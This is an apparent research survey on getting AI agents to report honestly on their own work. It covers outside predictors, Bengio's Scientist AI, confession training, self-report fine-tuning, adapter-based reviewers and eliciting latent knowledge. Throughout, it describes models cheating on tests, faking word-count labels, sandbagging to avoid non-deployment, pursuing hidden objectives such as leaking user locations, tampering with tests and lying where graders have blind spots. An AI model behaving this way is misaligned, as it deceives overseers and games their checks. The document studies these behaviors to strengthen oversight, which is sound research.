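A reporter without access to the actor's thoughts can still learn something about what the actor knows from the actor's choice, but only when that knowledge affects the choice. Suppose patch A has a 0.9 chance of success on half of the bugs and 0.5 on the rest, and only the actor can tell which bugs are which. Patch C always passes 60% of the tests, so the actor submits patch A only when its chance is 0.9. A reporter trained on submitted patches learns that patch A succeeds 90% of the time when the actor picks it. Its forecast then matches the actor's expectation, though it has never seen the actor's evidence. But if the two chances were 0.95 and 0.65, the actor would submit patch A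 every time, and the reporter would forecast 0.8 for both kinds of bug.

Oesterheld also suggests rewarding the actor for stating its expected goal reward, q, and showing this number to the reporter. Under the reward 2qu − q², the actor would report 0 for a patch with the leap-year fault, and the reporter would learn to lower its own forecast. This fixes the problem with the split for anything that affects u, but not for a slowdown that the hidden tests ignore. If the actor notices such a slowdown, neither its choice nor its honest q changes, so the reporter has to discover the slowdown itself. The split therefore removes the limit on side questions only where the reporter can find the answers without the actor's help.

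The developer could also give the reporter the actor's reasoning. jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, but objects that the overseer would have to understand how the agent's mind is built. This is easier with models that reason in words, but a written explanation helps only if it contains information an outsider could not have supplied.

The evidence on that is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model used an explanation to predict another's behavior. Explanations helped more when they came from the model being predicted than when they came from models in other families, which had seen only its inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage may have come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, showed it too.

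*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for predictions of a model's general tendencies. When models were given a record of their own past behavior, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with what they later did. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. Both findings can be right, because a model may know something about why it made a particular decision and still be a poor judge of how it usually behaves. The leap-year fault concerns a particular decision, so the result on explanations is more relevant.

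#### Shared internal layers

A reporter that takes the actor's activations as input could in principle use information in them that the actor has not written down. Many critics already have some of this access because they share layers with their actors. To test how much such access helps, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations for the same question.

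Across whole test sets, probes predicted a model's success little or no better from its own activations than from the best alternative. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about three quarters or more of the questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics, probably because models have learned different facts, while a mathematics problem is hard for similar reasons whichever model attempts it.

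Selecting disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong answer. This may account for some of the 5%, though the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics. The probes also read only the question, before the model began to answer, so they could not detect anything the model learned while working, which is when a coding agent would notice its leap-year fault.

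Any reporter that learns from results also has trouble with rare faults. If one patch in a thousand has a fault that only the actor has noticed, 10,000 training patches contain about ten examples. That may be enough if the actor's activations have a general pattern for "something is wrong here", since the reporter would also learn to recognize it from other faults. If each kind of fault has its own pattern, the reporter is unlikely to learn any of them.

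### When an overseer needs the actor's belief

For many decisions, the overseer needs a good forecast, and it doesn't matter whose it is. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes an outside predictor with eight billion parameters, trained on the past answers of eight models. With errors limited to 5%, using its forecasts to choose which answers to accept gave 30% more coverage (the share of answers accepted) than using the word probabilities of Llama3-70B, a much larger model. It also predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained on that model alone.

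Part of the outside model's advantage came from its knowledge of the subject. Qwen's lead over Llama in predicting Llama's correctness disappeared when the researchers hid Llama's answers, which suggests that Qwen had been using its greater knowledge to check them. A reporter that programs better than the actor may spot faults the actor missed, and an overseer would rather have the reporter's forecast than the actor's mistakenly optimistic one.

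An overseer needs the actor's belief to answer questions about the actor. Suppose two agents both submit faulty patches 10% of the time. One doesn't know which patches are faulty, while the other knows and submits them without a warning. A reporter that sees only finished patches will give both agents' work a 0.9 chance of passing. The overseer would want to train the first agent to program better, but would have a more serious problem with the second. Researchers have proposed other ways to get this information, including confessions, in which the model that did the work gives a separate account of where it fell short.

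### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have developed the idea of a separate reporter furthest. They proposed Scientist AI in 2025 and are now working on it at LawZero, a non-profit research organization. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities and pursues no goal. Separate software does any planning and may call on an ordinary, untrusted agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a patch to repair a weakness. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to succeed, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The software compares these probabilities with preset limits, then installs the patch, asks a person or refuses.

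#### How the Predictor learns

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the training idea and a partly formal argument that it is safe. A language model trained to continue human text learns to produce what people would write, including their boasts and attempts to persuade. The Predictor's training data instead records most text as something that somebody said. If a coding agent writes "this patch fixes the leap-year bug", the data records that the agent wrote this on a certain date. "The patch fixes the bug" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether it is true. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts.

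A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record. For the agent's message, these must include "the patch fixes the leap-year bug" and might include "the agent did not test the patch". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the data. This trains the Predictor on claims whose truth nobody recorded.

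The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of prior probabilities on the data. Because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, it contains no preference about what happens after someone reads a forecast. To keep training from introducing such a preference, Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between versions by their accuracy after release, since a version could do well by influencing events. Results observed later can be included in the data for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

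The Predictor can still estimate what its forecasts would cause. For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, it could calculate the chance of a run after each announcement. The surrounding software would then choose among 10%, 60% and 90% by a published rule, such as picking the least harmful forecast. This still requires a choice, but people can inspect the rule used to make it.

#### Hidden goals

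A Predictor could acquire a goal by accident even if nothing in training rewards one. Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

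They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions, and random errors rarely form such a pattern. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that favors dangerous Predictors. Both claims are plausible, but the argument depends almost entirely on them. Errors with a common cause can easily form such a pattern, and a single goal inside the network could be that cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that such Predictors remain rare among those with similar training scores, whatever causes the errors. This holds only if training doesn't favor goal-directed mechanisms for some other reason. Training might favor them if, for example, the machinery that predicts how people plan can also make plans.

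The bound covers only the Predictor's own hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of an agent built around the Predictor.

#### Capability and the actor's knowledge

It is also uncertain whether anyone can build a good enough Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting text into records but do not provide a finished method. Their design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, which gives up the large head start an existing language model would provide. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable, and their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. They also assume that practice on scientific and mathematical facts will carry over to subjects where most of the data is people's claims. The Predictor can decline to answer when it is unsure, but one that understood much less than the agent it supervised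 would have to block much good work or let some faults through.

A Predictor might also encode information that it doesn't express. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by having the Explainer state the reasons for a forecast in words. Each reason gets a probability that is used in the forecast, so a reason that doesn't support the conclusion worsens the training score. They acknowledge that this method would miss any beliefs that the Predictor represents internally but can't put into words.

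An overseer could ask the Predictor directly whether the coding agent knows of a fault in its patch. Bengio and colleagues count agents' beliefs among the things nobody can observe, so the Predictor would treat the claim that the agent knows of a fault as an unobserved statement and infer its probability from the code, the agent's messages and its past behavior. That inference could be useful, but no later observation would settle whether it was right, so the overseer could not score it with a proper scoring rule.

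## One model with separate rewards for its action and its report

The developer could have the coding agent write the report itself, in a second message after it submits the patch, and reward that message separately from the patch. This needs only one model, and the agent can draw on whatever it knew while it worked, which an outside reporter would have to infer.

Models often leave such information out of their ordinary answers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks that no model could complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. Three models cheated in 264 episodes altogether and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 (27%). Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the contradictory test in 238. When a model cheats and then says that all tests pass, its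 report is true in a narrow sense, so it is more useful to ask in a second message whether the model did what the user wanted.

### How confession training works

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, called confessions, in 2025. The model first completes a task, and a grader scores the answer as usual. The developer then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether its answer met each one and why, and mentions any conflicts or judgment calls. Another model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that a model that misbehaved keeps the reward its answer earned and can also earn the confession reward by admitting the misbehavior.

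In one example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to guarantee. It writes the letter anyway and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, which can fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model lists the word counts as an objective and reports it did not comply.

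The judge doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI can add confessions to any of its ordinary training tasks instead of relying on special tests of honesty. The judge doesn't see the model's private reasoning. Barak and colleagues said that showing the judge this reasoning didn't seem to help much, and they want a method that still works if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

The researchers measured the effect of training with tests unlike the training tasks, each with its own kind of bad behavior, and had a separate model sort the confessions. In the best confessions of bad behavior, the model names an objective and admits that its behavior violated it. In weaker ones, it mentions the behavior without calling it a failure, or says it is unsure whether the behavior happened. In the worst, it ignores or denies the behavior. Training made full admissions more common and expressions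 of doubt less common. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because most confessions were already correct.

On one test, the model became less likely after confession training to admit fully to sandbagging, which means answering questions wrongly on purpose. The model had been told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag. In most of the failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. A commenter thought this deserved more attention, since training had made the confessions worse in one of the rare cases where researchers had separately established the model's motive. Barak and colleagues agreed that it was worth studying, and that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why.

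They also found that models confess less often when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they broke it on purpose. A confused model that denies any fault is honest but wrong. A better confession reward can't fix this, because the model hasn't detected its mistake.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is in honesty. A model that moves from "I may have broken this rule" to "I broke this rule" may have stopped being evasive or started checking its work more carefully. The tests gave the model opportunities to misbehave, but not necessarily a reason to lie about it afterwards. A more direct test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure whether training on other tasks makes it stop.

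### Why confessing might be the easiest way to earn the reward

If models can fool a judge when it grades their answers, they can presumably also fool it when it grades their confessions. Barak and colleagues accept this but hypothesize that an honest confession is still the easiest way to get a high score.

Suppose the coding agent has a 10% chance of writing a patch that really passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake. Faking then gets it more reward on average. Suppose also that denying the cheating in its confession would fool the judge 50% of the time. An honest confession gets more reward if the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy. The agent knows which trick it used and can point to the line of code, so the judge only has to check that line instead of searching the whole patch for faults. Cheating should be easiest to prove when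 it is blatant and deliberate.

An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. Barak and colleagues trained a model on tasks with word-count rules and used the same judge, which counted words poorly, to grade both answers and confessions. As the model learned tricks such as the false "(12)" labels, the judge caught fewer of the bad answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the rules, so it wasn't just confessing to everything. Word counts are a favorable case, though, because even a judge that counts badly can check one sentence once the confession has identified it.

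#### Objections from commenters

One commenter doubted that the incentive would hold for subtle misconduct. The judge rewards a confession for being complete and accurate, but it can detect an omission only if it finds the missing fault itself. The commenter imagined an agent that has tampered with its tests so cleverly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the agent confesses, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one 0, admitting the tampering earns 0.95 on average, while confessing only to a few minor faults earns 0.999.

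Barak and colleagues replied that they impose a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgment call, and are looking at ways to give the judge more computing power than the model it grades. In the commenter's example, the penalty for an omission would have to be more than 49 times the full score to make confessing worthwhile (this report's calculation, like the others below). Without any penalty, confessing would be worthwhile if the judge detected the tampering more than 5% of the time. A better judge therefore seems more practical than a larger penalty, where one is available.

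The commenter suggested a bonus that depends on how serious the worst fault the model accurately confesses is. A bonus of about 5% of the full score would be enough in this example. If the judge understood the explanation only one time in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the full score. The developer would also have to apply the bonus only to the confession. If it rewarded the action too, the agent would have a reason to commit a serious fault in order to confess it.

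Other commenters expected a capable model to work out when it is no longer in training and stop confessing then. Barak and colleagues conjectured in reply that honesty in confessions could become a reflex that a model could not suppress however intelligent it was, like a trained habit of writing an exclamation mark after the word "apple". They think such a model might instead try to trick itself by putting material into its own context that misleads its later confession, and they don't yet know how to prevent this. The sandbagging result also suggests that a habit of admitting wrong answers doesn't automatically extend to admitting the motive behind them.

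One proposal is to plant opportunities to cheat in the training tasks, so that the judge knows in advance what an honest confession should contain. This would let the developer reward admissions of very subtle cheating. But it depends on the model also confessing honestly on tasks without planted opportunities, and a model that recognized the planted ones could confess only to those. The most general objection is that a model might learn to write whatever its judge would believe, and this applies to any report that the judge cannot verify.

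Barak and colleagues replied that confessions needed more study before OpenAI deployed them, and that this work was under way. Users might fake a request for a confession to extract information that the model should keep private, so the researchers would train the model to confess only when the request comes in the system message, which the developer controls. In later, related work, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) teach models to flag misconduct as it happens instead of describing it afterwards.

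### Training a model to admit false answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit to more serious misconduct. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses no rewards. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions, each answered once correctly and once falsely. In every conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

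Four test tasks required the model to help a user while secretly pursuing another objective. In one, it booked flights for a group of visitors but had secret instructions to use only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it organized a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside address. Its instructions were to keep the hidden objective strictly confidential. The tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns. None of the training examples had mentioned hidden objectives.

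The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time Li and colleagues asked. After self-report fine-tuning, the model's admissions had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. When there was no hidden objective, the model falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the results held even when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story.

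In one further experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as ready-made text. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives, and on two tasks it admitted to having one much less often. Telling the model to give a false answer, which made the falsehood more nearly its own, partly restored the effect. The model seems to have carried over to the new tasks a habit of admitting its own falsehoods rather than an ability to spot falsehoods in a text.

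The second experiment used very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. Training the model to call these answers false, which they were, removed most of its honesty about hidden objectives. Training it to call them true, in line with its belief, restored much of that honesty. At least in this model, training on reports that matched its beliefs taught honesty better than training on reports that were factually correct.

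The hidden objectives came from written instructions, and Li and colleagues caution that a model may be less able to describe an objective it has acquired through training. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction from the system message, and the training made the model somewhat less obedient to such instructions in general, so some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience. The model also reported what its instructions told it to do whether or not it had succeeded, so an overseer would not learn the outcome from its report. It succeeded in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task.

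### What separate rewards remove

Suppose a single grader reads both the coding agent's patch and its confession. A faked patch might earn 1 if the agent keeps quiet and 0 if it admits the fake, so the agent gains a point by hiding it. With separate rewards, the patch earns 1 in either case and an honest confession earns something extra, so the agent is no longer directly rewarded for hiding the fake.

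The drawback is that training keeps rewarding the fake patch. If the developer deducts points from the patch whenever the agent confesses, the agent again has an incentive to hide what it did. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehavior but don't prevent it. The developer can still use confessions to fix the tests that the fake patch passed, as a commenter on their post suggested. An agent that cared about future tasks might realize that confessing leads to stricter tests, and so not confess.

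During training, the developer must also credit the action only for the task score and the report only for the report score. Suppose a sincere attempt to fix a hard bug usually leads to a muddled confession that scores 0.7, while a blatant fake leads to a clear confession that scores 1. If the training algorithm reinforces the whole response according to the sum of the two scores, the fake gets 0.3 more than the sincere attempt for being easier to confess.

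We can see what this changes by writing out one step of training. Let g_a be the direction in which a small change to the network's weights makes the chosen action more likely, and g_r the corresponding direction for the report. Let U and S be the amounts by which the task score and the report score exceed their averages. If the algorithm reinforces the whole response with the total, it moves the weights in proportion to

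(U + S)(g_a + g_r) = U g_a + S g_r + S g_a + U g_r.

With separate credit, the update is proportional to U g_a + S g_r, which leaves out the terms S g_a and U g_r. The term S g_a makes an action more likely because its report scored well, which can lead an agent to prefer predictable patches, or fakes that are easy to confess. The term U g_r makes a report more likely because the task went well. It averages out to zero if the report has no effect on the task score, but if a grader or reviewer reads the report before scoring the task, it trains the agent to write reports that please them.

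Both remaining terms still change the same network. When training strengthens a report by moving the weights a short distance along g_r, the log-probability of the action changes in proportion to g_a · g_r, which measures how far the two directions agree. This product would be zero if the action and the report came from two networks with no shared weights, but in a single network it can be positive or negative, and the rewards don't determine which. Separate credit removes the incentives that link the action and the report, but learning one can still change the other, and only experiments can show by how much.

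### How the two kinds of training affect each other

#### Effects of report training on the task

Self-report fine-tuning had surprisingly little effect on what GPT-4.1 did. Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often the model completed its hidden objective or escaped a monitor's notice. It performed as well as before on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, though it now tended to give short answers and had to be reminded to reason step by step. The training gives an overseer more information but doesn't make the agent behave better.

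The fine-tuned model mainly got worse at following instructions. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the original GPT-4.1 correctly followed the system message 72% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 61% of the time. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the false answers they had trained the model to give. Confession training doesn't teach the model to give false answers, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same harm from it.

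#### Effects of task training on the report

Training that concerns only the task can damage reports. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers without training it to admit them, its accuracy in saying whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%; guessing would score 50%. The training didn't reward misreporting, but learning to give false answers was enough to impair either the model's ability to judge them or how reliably it reported its judgment.

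Ordinary rewards can also teach a model to bluff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on problems in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and varies the ratio between two rewards, r and b. Models tended to become dishonest when r/b fell below about 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before training. This threshold would make sense if an honest attempt earns r only when it succeeds and a bluff always earns b, because the two then have the same expected reward when p × r = b. A model that succeeds 77% of the time needs a ratio of at least 1.30 to stay honest, and one that succeeds 66% of the time needs 1.52. Some runs just below the threshold became dishonest and then recovered, because the model got better at the task and honest attempts earned more than bluffs. This suggests that the coding agent will bluff most often on hard bugs. A separate reward for confessing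 does not change the incentive to bluff in the answer, and relies on the agent to admit the bluff afterwards.

Reinforcement learning may also change what a model's honesty depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that used invented documents to change a model's beliefs about its training. Some versions came to believe that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leaders demand honesty, and others believed the reverse. A version from late in reinforcement learning that believed its grader favored finishing the task ended up breaking an explicit promise 87% of the time. Its belief that the company's leaders demanded honesty evidently did little to restrain it. If confessions work the same way, a model may confess because it expects a grader to reward confession, and its reports could change if that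 expectation changed.

Task training can also improve reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) extends Plunkett and colleagues' work on whether models can describe random preferences they have learned. A model with 32 billion parameters learned the preferences of 100 invented characters from examples of choices alone. Late in training, its choices improved modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the faithfulness of its descriptions rose sharply, to 0.83. The researchers then removed parts of the training's effect layer by layer. After the rise in faithfulness, the model was sensitive to removals five or six layers earlier than it had been before. This suggests that the preferences had moved to a place in the network where the model could use them for reporting. Smaller models showed no such effect for random preferences.

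These results don't establish a general rule. Training a model to answer falsely made its reports worse, while training it to choose consistently made them better. In the confession experiment with the weak judge, the answers became more deceptive as the confessions became more honest, but the confessions had their own reward. A developer who trains an agent on a new kind of task therefore has to measure the honesty of its reports again, even if the report reward hasn't changed.

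### A switchable set of weights for the report

Developers can completely block influence in one direction, from report training to the task. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model does its work. Developers then switch it on, and the model reviews its own answer as an "honest persona" and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Since report training changes only the adapter, developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without affecting the task.

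They tested it on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and never admit doing so. One such quirk was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Half of the answers under review exploited a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The exploiting model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
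| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter on while rereading the conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

Ordinary Llama had never learned the quirks, so it could judge only from the visible text. Because it also had not been trained to review, the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% overstates the value of inside knowledge. The written reviews are better evidence because some of them correctly named the invented quirk behind an answer, although none of the quirks appeared in the adapter's training data.

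The version in the last row is less accurate even though its reviewer has access to the exact activations that produced the answer. In the more accurate version, the model rereads the conversation with the adapter on, which makes its activations slightly different from the originals. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter active during rereading may learn to amplify signs of misconduct. They trained each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

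Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reviews, because nobody knows what the model under review was thinking. Dietz and colleagues tried to keep only cases in which the model had knowingly misbehaved. But if Claude wrongly attributed a motive, the adapter would learn to make similar false accusations. In a confession, the model writes its own account, but a judge still has to decide which accounts to reward.

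Training the reports in an adapter protects the actor's performance on the task, but if the developer keeps training the actor, the adapter may no longer fit it. Training both at once may not solve this. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, seven of which had a hidden behavior, such as answering in French after a rare code word. They trained an adapter that got all seven to describe their hidden behavior. While the adapter answers general questions about the model, its training pushes the activations towards the pattern they show on the data that taught the behavior. The weights that hold the behavior have to stay fixed. When Kutsyk and Zieliński let report training change these weights too, the reports collapsed, possibly because training could then alter the behavior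 that the adapter was supposed to describe.

Li and colleagues tried the reverse arrangement, which left the agent unchanged. The original GPT-4.1 did the tasks, and the fine-tuned version answered questions about them afterwards. It still detected most of the hidden objectives, but it recovered fewer details and the cover stories now misled it. The fine-tuned version could see the hidden instructions in the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether a second model could report knowledge that exists only in the agent's activations.

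### Asking for an expectation

A confession concerns what the model has already done, and a judge decides whether to believe it. If the second message instead states q, the goal reward that the agent expects from its patch, the developer can score it against the hidden tests. The developer reinforces the patch with u, the actual goal reward, and the message with −(q − u)². A persuasive message can't change the test results, and an honest report earns the highest reward on average, so the developer doesn't have to rely on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy a judge.

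Separate credit also removes several of the limits on joint rewards. In a joint reward such as RLCR's, the forecast score can affect which patch the agent chooses, but with separate credit only u affects that choice, however heavily the developer weights the forecast. The agent can also answer side questions in its message. If the developer asks whether patch A will slow the program down, the agent's report of 0.5 doesn't lower the patch's reward.

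This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which concerns an agent that maximizes a single combined reward. Separate credit doesn't train the agent to maximize the sum of its two rewards. But training could still produce an agent that seeks high scores wherever it can get them, for example because it has learned on many tasks to look for whatever the graders reward. Such an agent would have a reason to submit the predictable patch C, and the theorem would apply to it.

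When reviewers read the forecast and act on it, separate credit removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate to attract help, so its best report for patch D is the honest 0.5 instead of 0.67. The agent can still gain by discouraging reviewers from helping a weak patch, because that makes failure easier to predict.

The developer also has to decide where the action ends and the report begins. The boundary should come at submission, because if the forecast score reinforced tests that the agent runs before then, the agent would again learn to give up repair time for a better forecast. The developer would use u to reinforce everything the agent does before submission, including its private reasoning, and the forecast score to reinforce everything after. The agent could then test the finished patch for as long as the developer allowed without making the patch worse.

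The experiments with separate training signals for answers and confidence come closest to this design. Their mixed results suggest that developers should train the report alongside the action from the start instead of adding it to a finished model.

A number also leaves out much of what a confession contains. An agent that has written special code to recognize the hidden tests can honestly report an expectation near 1, but if it confessed honestly, it would mention the special code. If the agent expects trouble on leap years, a report of 0.2 warns the overseer, but in a confession the agent can explain where to look. The developer could ask for both after the same patch and reward each differently.

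In the experiment on hard questions, Li and colleagues found that honesty carried over to new situations when the training matched what the model believed, but mostly disappeared when it matched the facts. Scoring forecasts by test results also trains the agent to match the facts, so it may have the same problem. Suppose the agent believes that a certain kind of patch passes 90% of the time, when it really passes 50% of the time. Training with squared error will lower its reports to 0.5. If the agent's own estimate falls too, the reports will be both honest and accurate. But the estimate it uses to choose patches might stay at 0.9, because that part of the network is trained on u. The agent would then have learned to report a number it doesn't act on, and checking its calibration wouldn't reveal this.

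## Reports that no one can check

Squared error can train the agent to forecast hidden test results honestly because the developer eventually runs the tests. Some questions never get a definitive result. Suppose the coding agent adds a login page to a program, and the overseer asks whether the page has a security hole. The developer can score the agent's answer only against what reviewers conclude, and the reviewers might miss a hole.

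A proper scoring rule then rewards the wrong report. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the page has a hole, and reviewers find holes of this kind one time in five and never raise a false alarm. The honest report is 0.9. But the reviewers will announce a hole with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so an agent penalized by squared error against their verdict minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.18. The scoring rule works as designed, but it elicits a forecast of the reviewers' verdict. The login-page examples and calculations in this section are original.

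### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization. Latent knowledge is what a model knows about facts that the people questioning it can't observe.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. One model, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Other software searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others lose it and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond would still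 be on its pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the sequences that lose it.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter that shares the predictor's internal layers, and to train it on scenes that people understand well enough to label correctly. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from only the footage and the actions. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, because the grader may not be a person.

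The coding agent could learn either habit from questions about login pages.

| Login page | Reviewers' conclusion | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hole (in training) | No hole | "No hole" | "No hole" |
| Obvious hole (in training) | Hole | "Hole" | "Hole" |
| Subtle hole that the agent has noticed (after training) | No hole | "Hole" | "No hole" |

Both reporters get the same reward in training, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one it has trained. If the people who label the training scenes make a mistake, the simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies the mistake.

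Better reviewers would catch more holes, just as more cameras would catch more tampering. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous for people to need more and more sensors to protect themselves from their own AI.

They also hold proposed solutions to an unusually high standard. They reject a training method if they can describe any coherent and physically possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. So an argument that a method could produce a simulator is enough for them to reject it, but it doesn't show that the method usually produces one.

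The problem also differs from paying human experts for forecasts. Friedl and colleagues point out that a client can set the payment so that honesty is profitable for the expert in each transaction, while a developer wants a model that stays honest after training, when nobody scores its answers.

### Graders with predictable blind spots

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this kind of training. In both, the grader forms a best guess from the evidence it can see. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

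The first theorem is that if a grader makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A grader makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training, its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given everything the agent observes. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to its environment.

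The agent earns the most by stating the verdict that the grader will probably reach. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that such a capable agent also has an accurate model of the world, so its best guess is the answer most likely to be true. The agent therefore states something it doesn't believe on the question where its best guess differs from the grader's probable verdict. For example, suppose reviewers always overlook holes that appear only when two users log in at the same moment. An agent that has learned this earns 1 for calling a page with such a hole safe and 0 for reporting the hole.

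One answer of this kind makes an agent dishonest by the paper's definition, so the agent might still be honest about everything that reviewers judge well. But an overseer most needs the agent's help with questions that reviewers misjudge.

Random mistakes do much less harm. Suppose reviewers judge every page correctly but record the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The most likely verdict is still the true one, so an agent that gives its best guess has no reason to lie. If it instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, its best report for a hole it considers 90% likely is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An overseer who knows the error rate can work back from 0.82 to 0.9. The overseer can't correct for a blind spot this way without knowing which pages the blind spot affects.

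A developer could try to make blind spots harder to exploit. Suppose three reviewers each miss a different kind of hole, and the developer picks one of them at random after the agent has answered. At least two of the three would see any hole in the page, so an agent that knows about a hole does best by reporting it. This fails if all three reviewers miss the same kind of hole, which is likely when they had the same training or use the same tools.

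The theorem also assumes that the answer doesn't affect the grader's verdict. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that can argue with its reviewers, but persuasion gives such an agent another way to gain from a false answer. The assumption that the agent is perfectly capable is less realistic. An agent that hasn't discovered which holes its reviewers miss may report them honestly, so the theorem is best read as describing what such rewards push an agent toward as it becomes more capable.

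### Rewards that can check only one of two answers

The developer can weaken this pressure if the agent can prove the grader wrong. Tests can show that a program is broken, for example, but not that it is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov study a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, even when the function has a bug. Most of their experiments use logic puzzles with the same structure, in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given rules.

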